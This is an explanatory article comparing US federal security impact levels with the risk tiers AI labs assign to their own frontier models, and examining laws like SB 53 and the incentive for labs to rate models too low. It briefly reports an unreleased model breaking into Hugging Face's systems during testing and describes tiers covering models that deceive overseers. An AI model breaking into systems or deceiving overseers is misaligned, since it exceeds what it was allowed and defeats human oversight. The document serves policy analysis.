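# Self-assigned risk tiers for frontier AI models and the incentive to rate them too low

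## How federal agencies and AI labs assign risk tiers to their own systems

A risk tier is a level in a ranked scale of danger that determines which safeguards a system must have. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, use such scales to decide how much protection a new model needs before employees or customers may use it. The company tests its model for dangerous abilities, compares the results with thresholds it has written itself, and chooses the tier. US federal agencies have similarly rated their own computer systems as low, moderate or high since 2004, and auditors have checked their work for much of that time.

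Federal agencies and AI labs both judge how dangerous their own systems are and assign them to tiers. The tier determines what the owner must spend on security and monitoring, or lose through restricted access and delay. Because a lower tier costs less, an owner can save money by under-classification, or giving a system a lower tier than the scheme's own criteria call for. Under-classification can be an honest mistake, but it is strategic under-classification when the owner does it to avoid the costs of the higher tier. Much of the argument over AI companies' tiers is about how often strategic under-classification happens and whether anyone outside the companies would rate more accurately.

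### The federal scheme

In the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA), Congress instructed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a standard for sorting federal information and information systems by the harm a security failure would do. NIST published *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, usually called FIPS 199, in 2004. Agencies must follow it for everything except national security systems, which have their own rules.

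A rating starts from three security objectives. Confidentiality means keeping information from people with no right to see it, integrity means keeping anyone from improperly changing or destroying it, and availability means being able to reach it when needed. For each objective, the agency assigns an impact level based on how a failure would affect its operations, its assets or individual people.

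| Impact level | Expected effect of a failure | On the agency's work | On people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Primary functions continue, noticeably less effectively | Minor harm |
| Moderate | Serious | Primary functions continue, significantly less effectively | Significant harm, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | One or more primary functions stop | Deaths or life-threatening injuries |

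These definitions rely heavily on adjectives. NIST does not specify the dollar amount that separates a "significant" financial loss from a "major" one, or how many hours a service must be degraded before it counts as lost. The clearest criterion is death or life-threatening injury, which is always rated high. An agency ignores probability at this stage and rates the harm as if the failure had already happened. It considers threats and vulnerabilities later, when it assesses the overall risk.

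Agencies write the result as three pairs:

SC = {(confidentiality, *impact*), (integrity, *impact*), (availability, *impact*)}

SC stands for security category, and each *impact* is low, moderate or high. For a single type of information, confidentiality may also be "not applicable," as with a public web page, which contains nothing secret. A whole system is always rated at least low for confidentiality, because even a server that serves only public pages has passwords and configuration files that need some protection.

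Without shared guidance, two agencies could easily rate the same payroll data differently. To reduce these differences, NIST issued a companion guide, Special Publication 800-60, in 2004 and revised it in 2008. The guide catalogs more than a hundred types of federal information, from benefits management to disaster monitoring, with a provisional impact level for each security objective. An agency lists the types of information its system handles, looks up the provisional levels, adjusts them to its circumstances, and combines them into a rating for the system.

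Agencies exercise most of their judgment in the adjustment. Some reasons for adjusting concern the system as a whole rather than any one type of information in it. Records that are harmless individually may become sensitive when thousands are collected in one place. A system that looks minor may feed a vital one. The system may belong to critical infrastructure, or its permanent loss may do far more damage than an outage of a few hours. Agencies can adjust down as well as up, and NIST expects them to record their reasons.

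A system's overall impact level is the highest of its ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, a rule known as the high-water mark. A system with two low ratings and one high rating is therefore high-impact. A second standard, NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS 200)* of 2006, required agencies to start choosing their security measures on this basis and gave them a year to comply.

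An example in FIPS 199 shows the whole sequence. A power plant uses a computerized control system to distribute electricity to a large military installation. The system handles real-time sensor readings and some routine administrative information. The first row below gives the provisional levels for "energy supply," the nearest entry in SP 800-60. The remaining rows follow the managers' decisions in the FIPS 199 example.

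| Step | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy supply information, provisional | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Sensor readings, as the managers rate them | Not applicable | High | High |
| Administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| System: highest value in each column | Low | High | High |
| System, after the managers' review | Moderate | High | High |

In the last step the managers raise confidentiality to moderate, because an intruder who could read the system's settings would learn something useful. The high-water mark then makes the whole system high-impact. The move from the first row to the second matters most, because if the managers had left the sensor readings at the provisional levels, every later step would have gone through without an error and the plant's system would have been rated moderate-impact.

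The overall level selects a control baseline, the minimum set of security measures for that level. NIST keeps the measures themselves in a catalog, SP 800-53, and since 2020 has kept the baselines in a companion volume, SP 800-53B. Counting each control and each enhancement to a control as one item, the low baseline has 149, the moderate baseline 287 and the high baseline 370. Rating the power plant's system high therefore adds 83 items, or 29 percent, to what it would need at moderate. (The step from low to moderate is larger still, at 138 items.)

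The count doesn't show how widely the additional controls vary in cost. Some require little more than paperwork, while others require major engineering work or ongoing spending, such as penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the system, or a backup site ready to take over operations. Agencies may also tailor a baseline by dropping controls that do not apply or substituting equivalents, if they document why. The impact level sets a starting point for spending that is fairly hard to depart from.

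NIST assigns the roles in its Risk Management Framework, last revised in 2018. The system owner usually proposes the impact level together with whoever is responsible for the information in the system, and also has to pay for the controls. An authorizing official, a senior manager who formally accepts the risk of running the system on the agency's behalf, then approves the level. If the system processes personal data, the agency's senior privacy official reviews the level too. The approval is a real check but not a fully independent one, because authorizing officials typically oversee the system's budget or run the program that depends on it.

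Independent review comes from the inspector general, an internal auditor who reports to Congress as well as to the agency head. Under FISMA, inspectors general (or outside auditors they choose) evaluate their agencies' security programs every year and test a sample of systems. They can criticize a system's rating, as one did with air traffic control systems, but they cannot change it.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

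The counterpart at an AI company is its safety framework, a published policy for testing its frontier models for severe risks and tying safeguards to the results. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the policies share, among other things, conditions for halting development and an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate what a model can do. METR adds that each policy is still a distinct approach. These differences make ratings hard to compare across companies.

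OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas of ability. Each threshold describes a level of dangerous ability that moves a model into a higher tier. An earlier version also had "low" and "medium" levels, but OpenAI dropped them because they had no operational effect. A model below the lower threshold, High, now has no tier.

| Area | High | Critical |
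|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks from start to finish on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved, or devises and executes novel attacks on such targets from a general goal |
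| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A High rating means that a model significantly increases an existing danger. A Critical rating means that it opens a route to severe harm with no ready precedent. The requirements for each tier depend partly on the area. In biology, a High rating requires strong security around the model and safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. In cybersecurity, it requires both of these, plus protection against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale use inside the company. In self-improvement, it requires only the security measures. A Critical rating requires far more in every area. Safeguards must be in place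 during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release, and the company must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

OpenAI's own staff run the tests. Before deployment, they put each model covered by the framework through automated evaluations. For each evaluation, the company has set in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The testers try to measure the model's full ability by using a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests. They then send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive," which may involve human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. The group considers the scores but is not bound by them, because OpenAI reserves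 a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests.

If the model has crossed a threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, describes the planned protections and the risk that would remain. The group then recommends for or against deployment. OpenAI asks the group to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

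"OpenAI Leadership," which the company defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision. Leadership also appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and can act without waiting for the group, which in OpenAI's phrase cannot "filibuster." The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Outside evaluators test a model only if OpenAI thinks the case warrants it and someone suitable is available. Staff can ask for a summary of the results and the advisory group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations. OpenAI publishes its results for major releases, with redactions where it sees a need.

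Who does the day-to-day work is disputed. In August 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the framework as belonging to a preparedness team that OpenAI had dissolved in July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, traced the claim that the team was dissolved to the *Financial Times* and reported OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

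Two further provisions let OpenAI change the consequences of a tier shown in the table. If a competitor releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change, and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and it must remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI can also amend the framework itself through the process it uses for deployments, in which the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and leadership decides.

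OpenAI announced such an amendment on August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment, and that it intended to involve outside organizations. During a test, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another model in development looked likely to reach Critical in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, models had begun to approach or reach thresholds that OpenAI had mostly imagined in 2023.

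OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by early December 2026, but it has released material that may go into one. On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run continues, and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. A November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes the protections at each stage, from research to use by staff to public release. Meanwhile, the old tiers remain in use. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for OpenAI's two November models. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra reaches High in AI self-improvement.

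OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to a model called Astra in September, which provides some evidence of the burdens the top tier places on a developer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation of the model, encryption of its saved copies, monitoring of everything it does, and an alignment test it must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also lists delays to parts of the model's development and release, and tight limits on who may use the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

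OpenAI estimates that the monitoring alone adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity being monitored. Not all of that increase is due to the tier, because OpenAI now requires the same monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for tests with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Because Astra was suspected of being Critical, OpenAI extended the monitoring to every use of that model with tools. A company that applies safeguards to all its strong models, whatever their tier, has less to gain from a low rating, at least with respect to those safeguards.

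### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and a third version in September 2025. Its tiers, called "critical capability levels", are levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company acts to reduce it. The 2025 version sets levels for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation of people's beliefs, and for AI research. DeepMind also describes, more tentatively, levels at which a model might be able to undermine human control. Each area has its own levels, so a model can reach the level for cyberattacks and be nowhere near the one for weapons. Most areas have only one level.

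DeepMind runs the tests itself, sometimes with outside help. It calls them early warning evaluations because it sets an alert threshold for each one below the critical level, aiming to raise the alarm before a model gets there. When a model reaches a critical level, DeepMind recommends a level of protection against theft, using the think tank RAND's scale of 1 to 5: level 2 for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, level 3 for a model that greatly accelerates AI research, and level 4 for one that could automate it. The company must also write a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and a governance body must accept it before general release. The February 2025 version named several such bodies, all inside Google, including an AGI Safety Council. That version also warned that DeepMind's adoption of these protocols might depend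 on whether other companies adopted similar ones. OpenAI has a similar provision about competitors, but with more conditions.

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023, and ASL-3 covered models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later. In October 2024 it redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards, with separate capability thresholds to determine when a model needed them. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons of mass destruction.

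Anthropic's procedure resembled OpenAI's but had a different burden of proof. Staff tested the model and wrote a capability report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the evidence was good enough to conclude that the model was below the threshold. If it was not, ASL-3 applied, which required defenses against persistent attempts at misuse and security good enough to stop most would-be thieves other than well-resourced states. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with power to appoint directors, learned of the decision. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place, it had committed to interim measures of similar strength or, failing those, to holding the model back. The company kept this close link between a model's level and the required safeguards until it changed the policy in 2026.

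### Where the two systems differ

A federal impact level describes the harm that would follow from a failure, while a lab's tier mostly describes what a model can do. OpenAI does derive its thresholds from scenarios of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The managers of a power plant can work out what losing their sensor data would do by thinking about the plant, but a lab has to test a model to learn whether it can break into a hardened operating system. A poor score may mean that the model is weak or that the test is. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on ability, "rather than a ceiling." Measurement error will therefore tend to push lab tiers down even when everyone involved is trying to get them right.

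Labs also have to assign ratings more often than federal agencies do. A federal system usually has a settled purpose, and its rating can stand for years if that purpose doesn't change. A lab has to rate a new model every few months and decide which smaller updates need their own rating. For smaller updates, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures if the new model is derived from one below High, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. One low rating can therefore cover a whole family of models.

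Federal agencies and AI labs also differ in who writes the criteria. NIST defines the impact levels for every civilian agency but runs few of the systems they apply to. "Moderate" therefore has the same definition at the tax authority and the weather service, though officials may interpret it differently. Each lab writes its own thresholds, and the executives who approve a model's tier can also approve changes to the thresholds. Ratings from different companies are hard to compare. For example, OpenAI's High in cybersecurity and DeepMind's critical level for cyberattacks use different wording and different tests.

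California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both require a developer to have a framework and disclose at least a summary of it, but they leave the choice of thresholds largely to the developer. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet their baseline requirements.

A federal tier also comes with a specific list of security controls. For a high rating, the list in SP 800-53B has 370 items, and an auditor can check which ones are missing. A lab's tier instead requires safeguards that are judged adequate. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the advisory group that judged the model's ability also judges whether the safeguards do so. Besides rating a model too low, then, a company can accept the higher tier and settle for safeguards that a stricter judge would reject. A federal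 system owner can do that only by tailoring the baseline, which leaves a written record.

The last difference is who audits the ratings. An inspector general cannot overrule an agency's rating, but must by law examine the agency's security program every year, has access to its records, and can report to Congress through a channel the agency head does not control. OpenAI's internal checks are a board committee and a procedure for employee complaints. Outside the labs, the nearest equivalent to an inspector general is probably the European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models itself but has no duty to audit each developer's tiers every year. In the United States, no official is responsible for checking whether a lab has put its model in the right tier.

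## The case for letting developers set the tier

The company that trained a model knows more about it than anyone else. Its staff know what data they used, which abilities they were trying to improve and which earlier tests gave misleading results. Critics of self-assignment accept this. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher grants that there was "a reasonable case" for letting the companies lead, because they understood their systems best and conventional regulation could not keep pace.

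A developer can also rate a model long before it is finished. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that want to comply with the European Union's code of practice. Under it, staff run quick tests and then check which tier the model is in. They do this whenever the effective computing power behind the model doubles, after each later phase of training, before new teams get access and before the model gets new tools. An agency that waited for a finished product would miss these stages, and a model can be dangerous before release, as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was.

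Testers need a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. The developer already has one, and giving copies to outsiders increases the risk that someone will leak or misuse it. But this advantage is partly the developer's choice, because under METR's template the company gives outside evaluators versions with minimal safeguards.

Outside testing can also be expensive. Semafor reported in September 2026 that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used the equivalent of $400,000 in AI tokens, the units companies use to charge for their models, and that OpenAI paid for it.

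Letting developers set the tier also helps keep dangerous information secret. A full account of why a model reached a biological weapons threshold might contain the instructions that make the model dangerous. A company that rates its own model can keep that material internal and publish only the conclusion.

The developer's advantage in knowledge has limits. OpenAI concedes in its Frontier Governance Framework that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and says it will work with national security officials on how to assess that risk. The government probably knows more than the developer about what would help an attacker, at least for nuclear weapons.

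Official criteria would also age quickly. Semafor argued that laws on AI become outdated "almost immediately," even when legislators hurry. New York's governor signed the state's frontier AI law in December 2025 and a heavily rewritten version in March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027. By contrast, the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions issued between February and July 2026. Revising a policy this quickly lets a company fix a bad threshold within weeks, but it also lets the company loosen a good one.

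Finally, a tier that is too high also does harm. It ties up security staff and computing power that a more dangerous model may need, and it keeps useful systems from people who would benefit. Cybersecurity is the clearest case, because the skill that lets a model break into a network also lets the network's owner find the weakness before an attacker does. An official who would be blamed for a disaster, but not for a delayed medicine, has a reason to rate high. But a rating that is too low is harder to undo, because nobody can recall a model that thieves have already copied, while a company can still release an overrated model a few months late.

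### Dean Ball on official standards

Dean Ball makes a more pointed version of this case in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 newsletter essay about AI systems that help build their successors. Ball notes that frontier models have no official safety or security standards, and opposes creating them for now. Ball thinks such standards matter but does not believe that "bureaucrats sitting around a table" could improve on what the labs already do, and thinks the odds are high that they would make safety and security worse. More capable AI will also change which standards are possible and desirable, so rules written today may become unsuitable.

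A common complaint about the new state laws is that they let the labs decide what safeguards a model needs. Ball calls this a limitation in one light and "a strength in another." Nobody yet knows the best safeguards, and Ball expects technologists to work them out before officials do. Ball therefore considers trusting the labs with the details "the best option on the table."

Ball defends the labs' freedom to write their own rules, but thinks this makes it more serious that nobody checks whether the labs follow them. Ball compares the situation to a law that made Walmart publish its accounts in a country with no auditors, where investors would have the numbers but no reason to believe them. Ball wants expert private bodies to verify the labs' claims, and discloses an unpaid advisory role at one organization working on verification and a small equity stake in an AI insurance startup. Those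 ties don't make the argument wrong, but they give Ball an interest in private verification, which would have less room to grow if government did the work.

The argument implies that if officials cannot write good thresholds, companies or other experts should write them. This does not justify full self-assignment, in which the company also decides, with nobody checking, whether its own model has crossed a threshold.

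### What the law requires

Current law mostly adopts the developers' view and adds disclosure. California went first, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's approach as "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed the year before.

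The main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Each must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify potentially catastrophic abilities. The thresholds "may include" several tiers, so a company doesn't have to use tiers. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

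New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter. According to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two statutes, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original act required a yearly independent audit and barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The March amendments removed both provisions, and the wording on thresholds now follows California's. New York did keep shorter deadlines for reporting incidents, and it gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules.

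The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet those duties. The code's safety chapter is more specific about tiers than either state law. According to METR's notes on its template, a company must have at least one tier above its models' current abilities for each major risk, but the code does not prescribe the tiers or their safeguards.

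| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the tiers | Developer (tiers optional) | Developer (tiers optional) | Developer (tiers expected) |
| Who assigns a model's tier | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| What the developer publishes | Its framework, and a report on each new model with summaries of its risk assessments | The same | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed |
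| What it reports to officials | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; critical safety incidents within 15 days | The same summaries; incidents within 72 hours | Its framework, a report on each model, and serious incidents |
| Who may check the rating | Nobody has a duty to; the attorney general can sue | Nobody has a duty to; the new office can add reporting rules | The AI Office; also outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe |
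| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025 for duties, August 2026 for fines |

The European fines come from the AI Act, and the start dates are those in the act as adopted in 2024. These fines are the only penalties in the table that grow with the size of the company. California's maximum penalty is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that must publish a framework.

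California can punish a company for dishonestly rating a model too low, but would struggle to punish one that simply judged poorly. If the company skipped a test that its framework promised, it failed to comply with that framework, and the attorney general can sue. The case is much weaker if the company ran every test and then misjudged the results. OpenAI's framework makes the decision a "holistic judgment," and a company that has made such a judgment has done what it said it would do. The ban on false or misleading statements would not help much either, since it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

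California would also struggle to detect a violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The three experts who led the governor's advisory group on frontier AI were more hopeful. In a statement published by the California Governor's Office (2025), they said SB 53 moved the state toward a policy of "trust but verify," though so far the act has relied much more on trust than on verification.

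California has since taken a step toward verification. In September 2026 the governor signed SB 813, which takes effect in January 2027. The California State Senate describes it as a voluntary framework for independent organizations that assess AI models. According to CIO Dive, a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Because SB 813's framework is voluntary, a developer can still rate its models without an outside check.

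Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to pre-empt state AI laws. Cooley noted that month that both statutes would stand until Congress or a court acted. When SB 813 became law six months later, its sponsor said that California was leading because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to, which suggests that Congress had still not pre-empted the state laws.

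### Two documents at each company

If a law holds a company to whatever it writes, the company has a reason to write carefully. Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded by publishing a second document for regulators and keeping their older safety policy voluntary.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published on December 19, 2025, sets out tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for sabotage or loss of control by the model itself. Anthropic said it would use this framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. Its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond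 or otherwise differs from" the law.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework followed on May 28, 2026. OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the new document applied parts of it to particular legal duties. The new document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the fuller framework that the EU code requires.

The new document has three tiers, while the Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity and biology, Tiers 2 and 3 closely track those thresholds, and Tier 1 covers weaker models. The new document uses California's broader definition of severe harm, which starts at more than 50 deaths rather than thousands. It also has tiers for loss of control, which cover a model's ability to deceive its overseers, although OpenAI calls most of that section exploratory. It has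 no tiers yet for harmful manipulation.

The Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to its High tier and a halt in development to its Critical tier, while the governance framework attaches no particular safeguard to any tier. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels," but it decides for itself what is acceptable.

This difference matters because California can enforce only the frameworks in the compliance documents. If OpenAI kept developing a Critical model without specifying safeguards, it would break its voluntary policy, but probably not the framework it could be fined for ignoring. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so a company could violate the law by secretly departing from its voluntary policy, but it would not violate this provision by openly changing the policy.

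Gallagher criticizes Anthropic's arrangement along these lines. The detailed commitments are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is not legally binding, while the binding compliance framework is "vague and discretionary." Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with. And if the company with the strongest reputation for safety treats the law as a reason to promise less, others will do the same.

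The criticism gained support in February 2026, when Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, found that the company had dropped its commitment to pause, though without lowering any protections already in place. The company had also added regular risk reports and a list of non-binding safety goals. Anthropic had said in December that SB 53 would keep companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly." That prediction held in a literal sense, because Anthropic made the change publicly. But the pause commitment was in the voluntary policy, and no regulator had any say in dropping it.

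Putting the promise in the compliance framework might not have preserved it. SB 53 lets a company change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The two-document arrangement therefore harms the public less than it first appears to, though it removes the chance of a fine if a company breaks a detailed promise that is still in effect.

Neither company seems to have answered the criticism directly. The closest thing to a reply is Anthropic's earlier argument that legal standards should be "flexible, lightweight requirements" that can adapt as experts come to agree on good practice. A reasonable defense along those lines is that if every sentence of a voluntary policy carried a legal penalty, company lawyers would cut the ambitious ones, and the public would learn less about what the company thinks it ought to do. That defense works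 only if the company keeps to the ambitious policy when doing so becomes expensive.

### What should happen if this view is right

If developers can be trusted to set the tier, their ratings should rise when the evidence warrants it, even when the higher tier costs money or delays a release. OpenAI says it has already treated models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule that out. Decisions like that are the most informative, because the company could have defended the lower tier. We learn little from a high rating for a model that has obviously passed every capability test. The case for trusting developers would be weaker if their models often fell just under a threshold, or if they rewrote thresholds as their models approached them.

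The second prediction is that disclosure will expose bad ratings. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes this case for SB 53, arguing that companies keep room to experiment while timely disclosures give the state the data it needs to deal with risks as they emerge. For this to work, outsiders must be able to spot a doubtful rating from what the company publishes, and the company must then correct it or defend it convincingly.

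Disclosure has already produced one challenge. Within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the Midas Project publicly accused the company of violating SB 53. Ball took no position on the accusation but saw the episode as proof that nobody has the standing to settle such a dispute.

Disclosure is also weakest for models that a company keeps to itself. California requires a public report only when a developer makes a model available to others. For models used internally, the state receives a summary of the risk assessment, which the law exempts from public records requests. An outsider may never learn which tier such a model was in or whether that tier was right.

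## The case that developers will set the tier too low

The main objection to self-assignment is that the company that knows a model best also bears the cost of a higher tier and can keep most of what it knows private. Gallagher writes that "the party with the most to gain from a model's release" both defines what is safe enough and judges whether the model qualifies. On Gallagher's view, even conscientious staff will produce low ratings if every high one costs their employer money.

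### When a low rating pays

The argument can be written as a single inequality. Let A be what the company saves by choosing the lower tier: the safeguards it doesn't have to build and the profit it doesn't lose to delay. Let p be the chance that someone detects the low rating and makes the company pay for it, and let L be the loss if that happens. A company that cares only about money gains from the lower tier when

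A > p × L

Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was reportedly $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). Suppose, for illustration, that a new model would raise revenue by 5 percent, that half of the extra revenue is profit, and that the higher tier would delay the release by a week. The delay would cost the company about $32 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so if the chance of detection is 10 percent, the expected penalty for one violation is at most $100,000. By choosing the lower tier, the company would save about 320 times that amount.

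Better detection alone would not change the result. Even if California caught every low rating, the maximum fine for a violation would cost the company no more than about five hours of delay would. One low rating could involve several violations, since California law penalizes misleading statements, deficient reports and departures from the company's own framework separately. But the state would have to prove 32 violations, each fined at the maximum, to cancel the gain from avoiding one week of delay.

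The $32 million estimate may be too low, because it leaves out the cost of the safeguards and Anthropic has kept growing. The annualized revenue figure in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) would raise the cost of the delay to $39 million. The estimate may also be too high, because some customers who can't buy the model this week will buy it next week. Even if nine-tenths of the lost revenue were only postponed, the remainder would be three times the maximum fine.

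California lawmakers considered much larger penalties. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The vetoed SB 1047 tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, they could reach 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The table below compares these penalties with two other possible losses, assuming that the computing power cost $1 billion and that the company's annual revenue is $67 billion, four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

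| What the company could lose | Loss if detected | Expected loss at a 10 percent chance | Does the low rating still save money, at $32 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 fine, one violation | $1 million | $0.1 million | Yes |
| SB 53 fine before the amendment | $10 million | $1 million | Yes |
| SB 1047 fine, first violation | $100 million | $10 million | Yes |
| SB 1047 fine, later violation | $300 million | $30 million | Barely |
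| Profit on 1 percent of revenue for a year | $336 million | $34 million | No, narrowly |
| EU AI Act fine, 3 percent of yearly revenue | $2 billion | $200 million | No |

The maximum European fine would deter a company even if the chance of paying it were only 2 percent, but the European Commission has barely begun to use its powers. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the Commission sent its first requests for information in September 2026. Mills also describes a US Senate bill with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If a low rating stood for a year, those fines could reach $91 million, which would outweigh the cost of the week's delay if the chance of detection were above 35 percent.

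Reputation may matter more than any American fine. In the example, the company would lose by rating low if discovery of the low rating cost it slightly less than 1 percent of a year's revenue in lost customers. It is unclear whether customers would leave. A bank might drop a supplier that had misjudged its model's hacking ability, but many customers benefit from an early release with few restrictions and may not care which tier the model was in.

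Liability could also reverse the result, because the victims of a disaster can sue even if no regulator questioned the rating. If leaving out the safeguards raised the chance of a $10 billion judgment by half a percentage point, it would add $50 million to the developer's expected costs. This deterrent weakens for the worst disasters, since a company can't pay more than it owns. Victims would also have to persuade a court that the missing safeguards would have prevented the harm.

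Employees can make detection much more likely by speaking up. If this raised the chance of detection from 10 to 50 percent, the loss needed to deter the company would fall from $320 million to $64 million. SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

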